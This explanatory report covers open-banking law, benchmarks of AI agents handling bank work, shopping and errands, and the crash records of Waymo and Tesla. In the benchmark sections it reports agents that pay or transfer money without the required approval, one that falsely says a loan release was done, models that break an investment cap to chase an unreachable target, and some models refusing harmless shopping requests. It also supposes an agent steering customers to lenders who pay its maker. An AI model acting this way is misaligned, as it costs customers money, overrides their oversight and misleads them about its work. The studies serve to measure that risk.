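Banks sued as soon as the rule appeared, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing it. The first compliance date, April 1, 2026, passed without effect, according to The National Law Review. In August the bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review (Mondaq, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 "Open Banking" Proposal To OIRA For Review*, 2026), but the rule's status was still unsettled in the autumn. The bureau reportedly plans to let banks charge fees after a certain number of free requests. Experts expect either the banks or the data companies to sue, depending on the details of the fees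 (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

States may act first. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026) describes New York bills that would ban fees and extend access to small businesses' accounts. It adds that the Kentucky order binds only the CFPB, so state officials might try to enforce the 2024 rule themselves.

Even a complete victory for open banking would not let agents act on a customer's account. Section 1033 covers access to data. The 2024 rule went slightly further by making banks share the details needed to start a payment, but it left the payment itself to other laws. JPMorgan could therefore comply in full and still refuse to let Muse make payments. Section 1033 can secure the read-only stage that Sacks recommends, but anything beyond that needs the bank's agreement or a new law.

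### Privacy, steering and creeping permissions

Delegation carries risks even when it starts with read-only access. According to the CFPB's notice, bank records can reveal a medical condition, a drug problem or money trouble. They can also help a criminal choose whom to rob. Cutting off an agent's access later does not by itself erase the data its maker has already collected. Few people study the terms before agreeing. In a Pew survey cited in the notice, 9% of American adults said they always read privacy policies.

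Joint accounts make consent harder still because one spouse can expose the other's finances, as Rosanna Bellini of NYU Tandon warned. People can avoid most of this problem by connecting only accounts in their own name, but the AI then gets a less complete picture of their finances. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. It also says users can opt out of having their interactions train its models, so the data of anyone who never finds the setting can be used for training.

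An agent may also serve its maker at the customer's expense. The National Law Review gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for the best mortgage, and the agent applies to a more expensive lender that pays the agent's maker a referral fee. If the customer borrows $300,000 over 30 years at 6.25% when another lender would have charged 6%, the extra cost is about $48 a month, or roughly $580 a year. That would cancel the entire gain from moving $10,000 of savings. The customer might never find out, because the agent compared the lenders.

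Human brokers and comparison websites have similar conflicts of interest, so this is an argument for rules more than for a ban. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, suggests independent audits, protection against self-dealing and an "off" switch. Competition would also help, provided customers can leave. Schneier (2025), in *Privacy for Agentic AI*, worries about lock-in and favours standards that work with any company's AI. An agent that has spent three years learning a family's bills and habits will be hard to replace, even if its advice gets worse.

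Finally, small permissions tend to grow. A customer might connect an account to see a spending chart, then let the agent draft payments, then tire of approving them and allow everything under $200. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the customer might not have agreed to the final arrangement at the start. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start doing so by reflex, so Muse lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks go ahead. People are then more likely to consider the remaining requests properly, but the agent also does more without asking.

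The limited version recommends widening access gradually, and only as evidence supports it. People can just as easily widen access for convenience, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Extending the 2024 data rule's one-year expiry to payments would partly solve this, because an agent would lose its power to act after a year unless the customer reviewed and renewed its permissions.

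## How often AI agents get money and everyday tasks wrong

Anyone who plans to gradually give an agent more access needs to know how often it makes mistakes. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that researchers give to many AI models and score in the same way. On recent benchmarks for bank work and everyday errands, the best models fail roughly half the tasks. Most of these tasks are harder than paying an electricity bill, so an agent would probably get a simple bill wrong less often. The failure rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, or what happens to the money when it fails.

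### Average success and reliability

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. If an agent fails the same fifth of its tasks every time, its owner can learn to do those tasks themselves, but if it fails at random, the owner has to check everything.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this difference. The team, from Princeton University, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

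- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks the rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

The team tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, rearranged the data and made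 tools fail at random.

To score consistency, the team took the share of successful runs on each task, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8, so it scores:

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

An agent that succeeds at a task in all five attempts scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores only 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent and its owner can stop giving it that task. The final score is the average over all tasks.

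Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and a barely visible one on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more realistically. On the airline tasks, though, most models' confidence didn't help identify which tasks they had got wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For the other models, an instruction to check with the owner when unsure would achieve little.

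Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy, so their results are compatible with agents making fewer mistakes than they did two years ago. A model whose accuracy rises from 60% to 90% fails a quarter as often, even if its remaining failures are just as erratic as before. The researchers found that the failures that remain are still hard to predict.

The airline tasks also involved money. The researchers had a language model check each transcript for four kinds of rule violation, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

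The airline results come from only 26 tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50. The models' accuracy rose significantly when the Princeton team dropped the flawed tasks, so some of the failures that benchmarks record are caused by errors in the benchmarks themselves.

### Simulated bank work

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested newer models on tasks much more closely related to using bank accounts. Its 50 tasks, set at two simulated banks, include paying off a truck loan and correcting a wrongly charged fee. The agent gets a single set of instructions in half the tasks and works with a simulated manager in the other half. The manager supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions partway through. Four models each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. An attempt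 fully passes only if the agent meets every requirement, including those for payment amounts and records.

On single-instruction tasks, the share of full passes ranged from 34% for xAI's Grok 4.7 to 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On tasks with a manager, it ranged from 36.5% for both Grok and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 44% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With only 25 tasks of each kind, most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

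A customer who delegates a monthly chore needs the agent to succeed every month. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Rupawalla estimated it from the eight attempts. If an agent passed c of them, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all eight. Take a task that the agent passed six times:

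- pass^1 is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.
- pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two passes.
- pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%.
- pass^8 is 0, because two of the eight attempts failed.

Averaging over the 25 tasks of each kind gives these results:

| Model and type of task | One attempt | Two in a row | Four in a row | Eight in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, single instruction | 55.0% | 44.1% | 35.8% | 32.0% |
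| Claude Opus 5.5, single instruction | 42.0% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, single instruction | 38.5% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7, single instruction | 34.0% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with a manager | 44.0% | 29.6% | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with a manager | 42.5% | 36.3% | 28.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with a manager | 36.5% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
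| Grok 4.7, with a manager | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |

The models differ more in how fast their pass rates fall over repeated attempts than in their pass rates on a single attempt. If GPT-6.1 Sol had an independent 55% chance on each attempt at every task, it would pass all eight attempts less than 1% of the time. It managed 32% because it passed eight of the 25 tasks every time and five of them never. A bank could work with that pattern by giving the model only the eight tasks it always passed. Grok was much less dependable. It passed 22 of the 25 manager tasks at least once but none of them all eight times, so one success would have told a bank very little about whether the next attempt would succeed.

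In one task, the agent had to credit a business for two returns after deducting processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. The transcripts show that in 27 of the 32 attempts, the agent charged the fees twice, first by subtracting them from the credits and then by charging them as separate items. Either step would have been reasonable alone, but in 23 of those attempts, doing both left the business $344.20 short. All four models made this mistake, and only three of the 32 attempts passed in full.

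Some agents also paid without permission. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which the manager had to approve any fee waiver and any loan payment, transfer or draw above $25,000 in advance. Agents took such an action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of them (16%) no earlier approval matched it. In 31 of the 41, the agent had no approval when it acted. In five it exceeded the approved amount, and in five it fell short of the exact amount approved. In one case, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 and asked to raise the amount to $51,800. It saw that the new request was still pending but transferred the larger sum anyway, three minutes before the manager approved it. Grok, the least consistent model, made none of these errors in 67 attempts.

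In 173 of the 574 single-instruction attempts where the agent reached an acceptable main decision, it left some of the required work undone. Agents could also misreport their own work. In the truck loan task, one agent told the customer that the bank had released its claim on the truck, when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it. A customer who relied on that report would not have known that the release was still outstanding.

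These failure rates do not apply directly to household chores. A typical reference solution for a single-instruction task opens 15 documents and makes 33 tool calls, far more than an ordinary bill should need. The marking is also strict. In 31 of the 32 attempts at an equipment loan task, the agent replaced a review note and lost one fact recorded in it. Those attempts did not get a full pass, although the mistake alone did not take money from anyone.

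The benchmark is also hard for outsiders to check. Its one author keeps the tasks and full transcripts private so that future models can't train on them, which means nobody else can look for faulty answer keys like those found in τ-bench. Language models helped to write the tasks, Grok played the manager, and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the work, including its own. Claude Opus 5.5 marked everything a second time and agreed on about 98% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, which makes careless marking unlikely but does not rule out a bias that both models share. The study also compares the four models only with one another, not with people doing the same tasks in the same conditions, so it can't show whether a bank clerk would have double-charged the fees less often.

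### Breaking rules to reach a target

An agent can also lose money by pursuing its goal too hard. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (November 2026), Ling, Han and Wang tested eight models on 828 simulated business decisions, such as managing a portfolio, setting wages or pricing goods on an online platform. Each case has a goal, such as a higher return, and a rule that limits how the agent may reach it, such as a cap on how much it may invest in one risky asset.

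The models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions they took. Even when neither the user nor another character pressed the agent to break it, and the agent only had a goal to meet, the rate was 10.1% to 29.5%. The contrast was sharpest for the portfolio cap. All eight models kept to the cap when a user asked outright for a trade above it, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they only had a target return to reach.

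A longer test ran for 30 rounds and raised the target return every ten rounds. All eight models respected the cap for the first ten. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could return, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. In a matching test where the target never rose, no model broke the cap. The higher target therefore caused the violations, and they began abruptly, so there was no sign of them in the first ten rounds.

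Ling and colleagues studied business roles, and in their longer test they set targets that could not be met within the rules. Customers can do the same by accident. Someone who tells an agent to earn 7% on their savings with no risk may be asking for something that no account offers. The agent should report that it can't be done, but most of the models in that test kept trading.

The models in this study are also older than those in Bank-World. None came from Anthropic, and the newest included GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, an open model from China. Those two had the lowest average violation rates under the ordinary conditions of the main test, at 10.7% and 8.5%, which suggests that newer models follow rules better. But in the longer test, where the target became unreachable, both broke the cap in at least 90% of the later rounds.

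### Shopping and booking

AI agents often fail to complete purchases and other everyday tasks on real websites. In the spring of 2026, *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 live sites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. The researchers' software blocked the final request, so no order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of all tasks and 23.1% of the travel tasks. People had completed every task beforehand to provide a reference.

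Many of the failures had little to do with poor judgement. Websites blocked the agents as suspected bots, some models refused harmless requests, and others filled in everything but did not press the final button. *ClawBench* is therefore a better measure of how useful an agent is on today's web than of how dangerous one would be with a credit card. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for the shops themselves, similarly argues that failures on live sites mix the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. All eight models tested have also since been superseded.

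A test by journalists in November 2026 followed the same pattern with a product that people use. In Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), reporters gave Meta's agent Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, and approved each purchase. Muse bought several items, some of which arrived by the deadline. It tried and failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, a cosmetics chain that had partnered with Meta, then bought a present from Sephora instead. Ulta said its automated security had blocked some requests, which Meta disputed. Five recipients are too few to estimate an error rate, but the failures described wasted the shopper's time rather than money.

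In other tests, agents bought the wrong things. In a Visa simulation, 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair-styling tool got it right only 57% of the time, according to *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita that cites Fortune. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compared each agent's final basket with what the shopper wanted. The most successful agent reached the shopper's goal in 66% of cases. It also tended to overbuy, and about one in nine items in its baskets did not belong there. The study covers models that anyone can download and run, which are generally weaker than the best commercial ones.

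The broadest recent test, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the research that comes before a purchase. Its 77 tasks include choosing a product, planning a trip and finding a flat to rent. The agent submits a written result, and a language model marks it against fixed criteria and the live web pages the agent cites. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 tasks (54.5%). Each model had only one scored run per task, so the results do not show how consistent it is.

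Many of these failures would have been mild in practice. Among the top-scoring agents, 72% of the components that lost marks scored 4 out of 5. Their most common research error was adding a plausible detail that was not on the cited page. Cheaper models made more serious errors. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, was asked to compare prices for a pair of sneakers at the brand's own shop and several major retailers, but it returned five offers from the same retailer. An agent that bought the cheapest of the five might have overpaid even if it carried out the purchase correctly.

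Results also go out of date. Huang and colleagues regraded one set of finished work after 30 days, and its average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because the web pages it relied on had changed. An agent that plans a purchase a week ahead needs to check the price again before buying.

### How small errors add up

Most tasks have many steps, so an agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still often fail the whole task. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

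| Success at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to simple tasks that an agent repeats. A household with eight bills a month has 96 a year. An agent that pays each one correctly 99% of the time has a 38% chance of making no mistakes that year, and will make about one on average. At 99.9%, the chance of making none rises to 91%.

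Long tasks often go better than the formula predicts, because it assumes that agents never correct their errors. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back, and one that mistypes an amount may notice it on the confirmation page. Errors also cluster, though the formula treats them as independent. GPT-6.1 Sol typically made 27 tool calls on each single-instruction task in Bank-World and passed 55% of the tasks, which would fit a success rate of about 98% per call if errors were independent. But it passed some tasks every time and never completed others, so its errors came mainly from kinds of work it handled badly.

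Because agents' errors cluster, it is easier to predict where an agent will fail, but having a second agent check the first is less effective. If each agent independently misses one error in a hundred, both will miss only one in 10,000. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying error rates in this way, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Using a model from another company as the checker may help less than hoped. In Bank-World, models from four companies charged the same fees twice, and any of them might have approved another's work.

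### Time horizons

People who expect agents to take on much more work soon often point to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is useful for tracking progress because it puts very different models on one scale. But it is a poor guide to whether people can depend on a model, because tasks like paying bills require a success rate far above half.

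Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, and is equally likely to go wrong at any moment of a task. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then 0.5 raised to the power t/8. Solving for higher success rates gives much shorter tasks:

- 80% success: about 2 hours 35 minutes
- 99% success: about 7 minutes
- 99.9% success: about 42 seconds

Real models do not follow this curve exactly, but their horizons do shrink as the required success rate rises. In 2025 METR, the research group that introduced the measure, estimated that one leading model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%, compared with the 19 minutes the curve would have predicted.

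A time horizon also counts every failure the same, whether the agent gives up and leaves the money where it was or sends it to the wrong account. And METR's tasks come largely from software work, where an agent can often run its code, see an error and try again, but it can't test a bank transfer that way before sending the money.

### How fast agents are improving

The main reply to all these figures is that they will soon be out of date. *EverydayBench* supports this, because it ran several generations of OpenAI's models on the same tasks, with the same harness and the same effort setting. OpenAI released all four of these models in 2026:

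| Model | Tasks passed out of 77 | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30 | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 49% |

The pass rate more than doubled within a year, so results from spring tests such as *ClawBench* come from agents that few people would now choose. The small dip at GPT-6 Sol is three tasks, which could easily be chance with one run per task.

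Some supporters go further and argue that reliability needs no separate attention, because a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but say today's models are far from that point. At any lower level of accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable they are. The Bank-World results show this in newer models than the ones Rabanser and colleagues studied. On the tasks with a manager, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 42.5% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 on 44%, but Sol was two and a half times as likely to pass eight in a row.

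The evidence on whether models are becoming more reliable is mixed. The Princeton study found that rule-breaking and overconfidence, which matter a good deal for an agent with a bank account, had fallen noticeably in recent models, but consistency had hardly improved. No published test has tracked pass^k on banking tasks across several generations of models, since Bank-World covers only one. The models of late 2026 may well be more consistent than their predecessors without anyone having measured it.

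Customers may also get worse results than the best published ones. In *EverydayBench*, moving GPT-6 Sol from its lowest effort setting to its highest raised its pass rate from 30% to 45% but made each task cost about five times as much. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap and fast model, passed 25%, less than half the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. One small OpenAI model passed 22% of the tasks in one harness and 13% in another at the same effort setting. The company behind a free or $20-a-month agent usually chooses the model, effort setting and harness, and it has a reason to keep costs down.

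Rapid improvement also makes an agent's past record less useful. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact system tested, and that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools requires retesting whatever the change affects. A customer may trust an agent with more after it pays every bill correctly for six months, and its maker may replace the model a week later. The new model will probably be better on average, but it may fail on bills the old one paid correctly.

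## How safely AI drives compared with people

Few published tests of AI agents include people doing the same tasks. Driving is an exception, because police have recorded human crashes for decades and American companies must report crashes involving automated cars. These records show clearly that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do on city streets in the same areas. Tesla's driver assistance covers many more miles, but the public data on it don't allow a fair comparison with people.

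### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of fault. Waymo publishes the rates and the differences, from which the crash counts below follow:

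| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The gap is much narrower for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, probably because even a very good driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

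### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The human benchmark is based on police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles in the counties where its service runs. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

They then adjust for location, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Suppose half of a city's traffic is downtown, with six crashes per million miles, and half is in the suburbs, with two. The city average is four. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, a fairer benchmark is:

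0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles

Waymo also corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but only in the any-injury benchmark. A federal study estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without the correction, that benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no correction, so any unreported crashes of those kinds make human drivers look slightly better than they are.

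Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which has required them since 2021. Waymo counts a crash only if its car made contact with something, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the Waymo and human figures comparable but misses some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the crash, in which two people complained of back pain. Waymo's headline figures exclude it because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway.

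### Checks on Waymo's comparison

Waymo chose the method and publishes the results, so it matters whether outsiders reach the same conclusion. The most thorough outside study is by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and most of the others were minor bumps.

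This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reports don't record whether anyone was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes, but even if someone was hurt in each of them, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72% lower.

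The study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Two of the three authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. The company's descriptions could well influence a reader. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read similar reports from every operator. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. The study's human readers may be harder to mislead, but they relied on the same kind of text.

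The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate there, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. Their human rate covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the denser city itself. Once the correction for unreported crashes is removed, Waymo's injury benchmark closely matches the IIHS figure for Phoenix and Los Angeles but is more than three times as high for San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes in Waymo's "expected" total.

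Using the IIHS rate for the San Francisco area in Waymo's calculation, with the same correction for unreported crashes, would lower the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to about 625. Waymo's 183 would then be 71% fewer than expected instead of 82%. Dropping the correction everywhere as well would reduce the difference to 57%. Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than expected, even though these assumptions are harsh, since dense city streets are more dangerous and people do leave crashes unreported.

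Small numbers are a bigger problem for the 95% figure, which rests on three serious crashes. If chance alone explains the variation, Waymo's true average over the same distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the 58 expected from human drivers. The count may also rise slightly, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The counts for individual cities are too small to show much. Human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so its record of none could easily be luck.

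Crash rates do not show who caused a crash, so Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. In 24 other crashes, someone hit the Waymo from a different direction. The Waymo's behaviour may have contributed to most of the remaining six, usually because it stopped in a bad place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

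In the clearest case of a moving Waymo hitting someone, a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour and that a human driver could not have slowed as much. But it was drop-off time, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry.

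Insurance claims offer another check, because people have a reason to claim for damage even if they never call the police. Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. According to Human Progress, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78 for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with an expected 26. But Waymo helped to write the study, both injury claims were still open, and the mileage was less than a tenth of Waymo's total today.

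### Drunk drivers, newer cars and empty seats

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver crashes less often than average, so beating the average does not show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate.

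Drunk driving is unlikely to explain the gap in serious crashes, though. About 30% of American road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. Taking 30% off the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers leaves about 41, compared with Waymo's three. Other bad driving would lower the number further, but would have to account for most of the remaining crashes to close the gap. Waymo's advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller than 95%, and no one has measured it directly on the road.

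Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car and have better safety equipment. To account for this, the Swiss Re study separately compared them with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

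Empty cars explain more of the difference. Driverless cars often travel empty, for example on the way to collect a passenger, so they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang looked at more serious crashes of driverless cars from all operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of them, against 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had someone in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%.

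As a rough estimate, if all of Waymo's crashes were as likely to hurt someone as those of the occupied cars in Jang's sample, its 183 injury crashes would become about 285, still 72% fewer than expected. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are also down, by 82%, and Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. At Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if a robotaxi drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. But a robotaxi that carries people who would otherwise have taken the train adds crashes without preventing any.

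### Deaths

Waymo has not yet driven far enough for road data to show how much it reduces deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo counts three serious crashes, including any fatal ones, so by its own count at most three were fatal. A driver no safer than average would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

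The deaths that have made the news also provide little evidence about Waymo's driving. *Data*, an article in the Arizona Daily Star, found one death in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after another driver hit him and fled. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

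Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of data with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that humans had, so they can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that only software would make.

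### Tesla's driver assistance

The crash record of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, measures the software and a supervising person together. If the person brakes in time to prevent a crash, the software's mistake doesn't appear in the record. A low crash rate therefore doesn't show how the software would drive alone. Supervision also has its own dangers, because people find it hard to keep watching a system that usually works.

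Tesla executives have claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. A Reuters investigation in May 2026 challenged that claim (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla had counted crashes in its own cars only if an airbag deployed, then compared them with federal figures for all crashes that needed a tow truck, many of which are less severe. According to Electrek (2026), this mismatch alone inflated the claim by a factor of three, so "ten times safer" would become roughly three times.

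Even that reduced figure would overstate FSD's safety. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* notes that Tesla compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. Ten of the eleven traffic safety researchers who reviewed the figures for Reuters considered them misleading, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026).

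Tesla also gave these statistics to regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden. One of its managers told Swedish officials that FSD could save 32,000 lives, an estimate based on every vehicle in the United States being a Tesla running FSD. The Dutch regulator has approved the system and is seeking approval across the EU, while Sweden's transport agency says it will consider more than the headline figures.

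The latest American data are worrying but hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which Tesla's driver assistance was on and an airbag deployed, more than two and a half times the number a year earlier. Much of the increase must come from people using the system more, but Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. City driving is harder, and its share of the miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) rose to 42% in Tesla's October report, from 36% eleven months before. These figures don't show how often people would have crashed on the same trips without FSD.

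By October 2025, Tesla Deaths' *Digital record of Tesla crashes resulting in death*, a list that volunteers compile from news and federal reports, included 65 deaths with Tesla's driving systems switched on. Two involved FSD, and the rest involved Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported another three fatal crashes in November 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two others, in which Autopilot was reportedly active when the cars stopped suddenly on freeways before the impact. These counts don't show how safe the systems are, because Tesla drivers cover billions of miles with them on and the lists include crashes that other people caused.

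Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential business information, which makes the cases harder to assess. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), calls for better federal data on automated driving.

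NHTSA has opened several investigations of Tesla. One began in October 2024 after cars using FSD crashed in sun glare, fog and dust, killing a pedestrian in one case. Another began in October 2025 after reports that FSD had run red lights and steered into oncoming lanes, and it covers about 2.9 million cars. The agency is also examining whether Tesla reports crashes properly. Opening an investigation does not mean NHTSA has found a defect, but the agency can demand records that Tesla withholds from the public.

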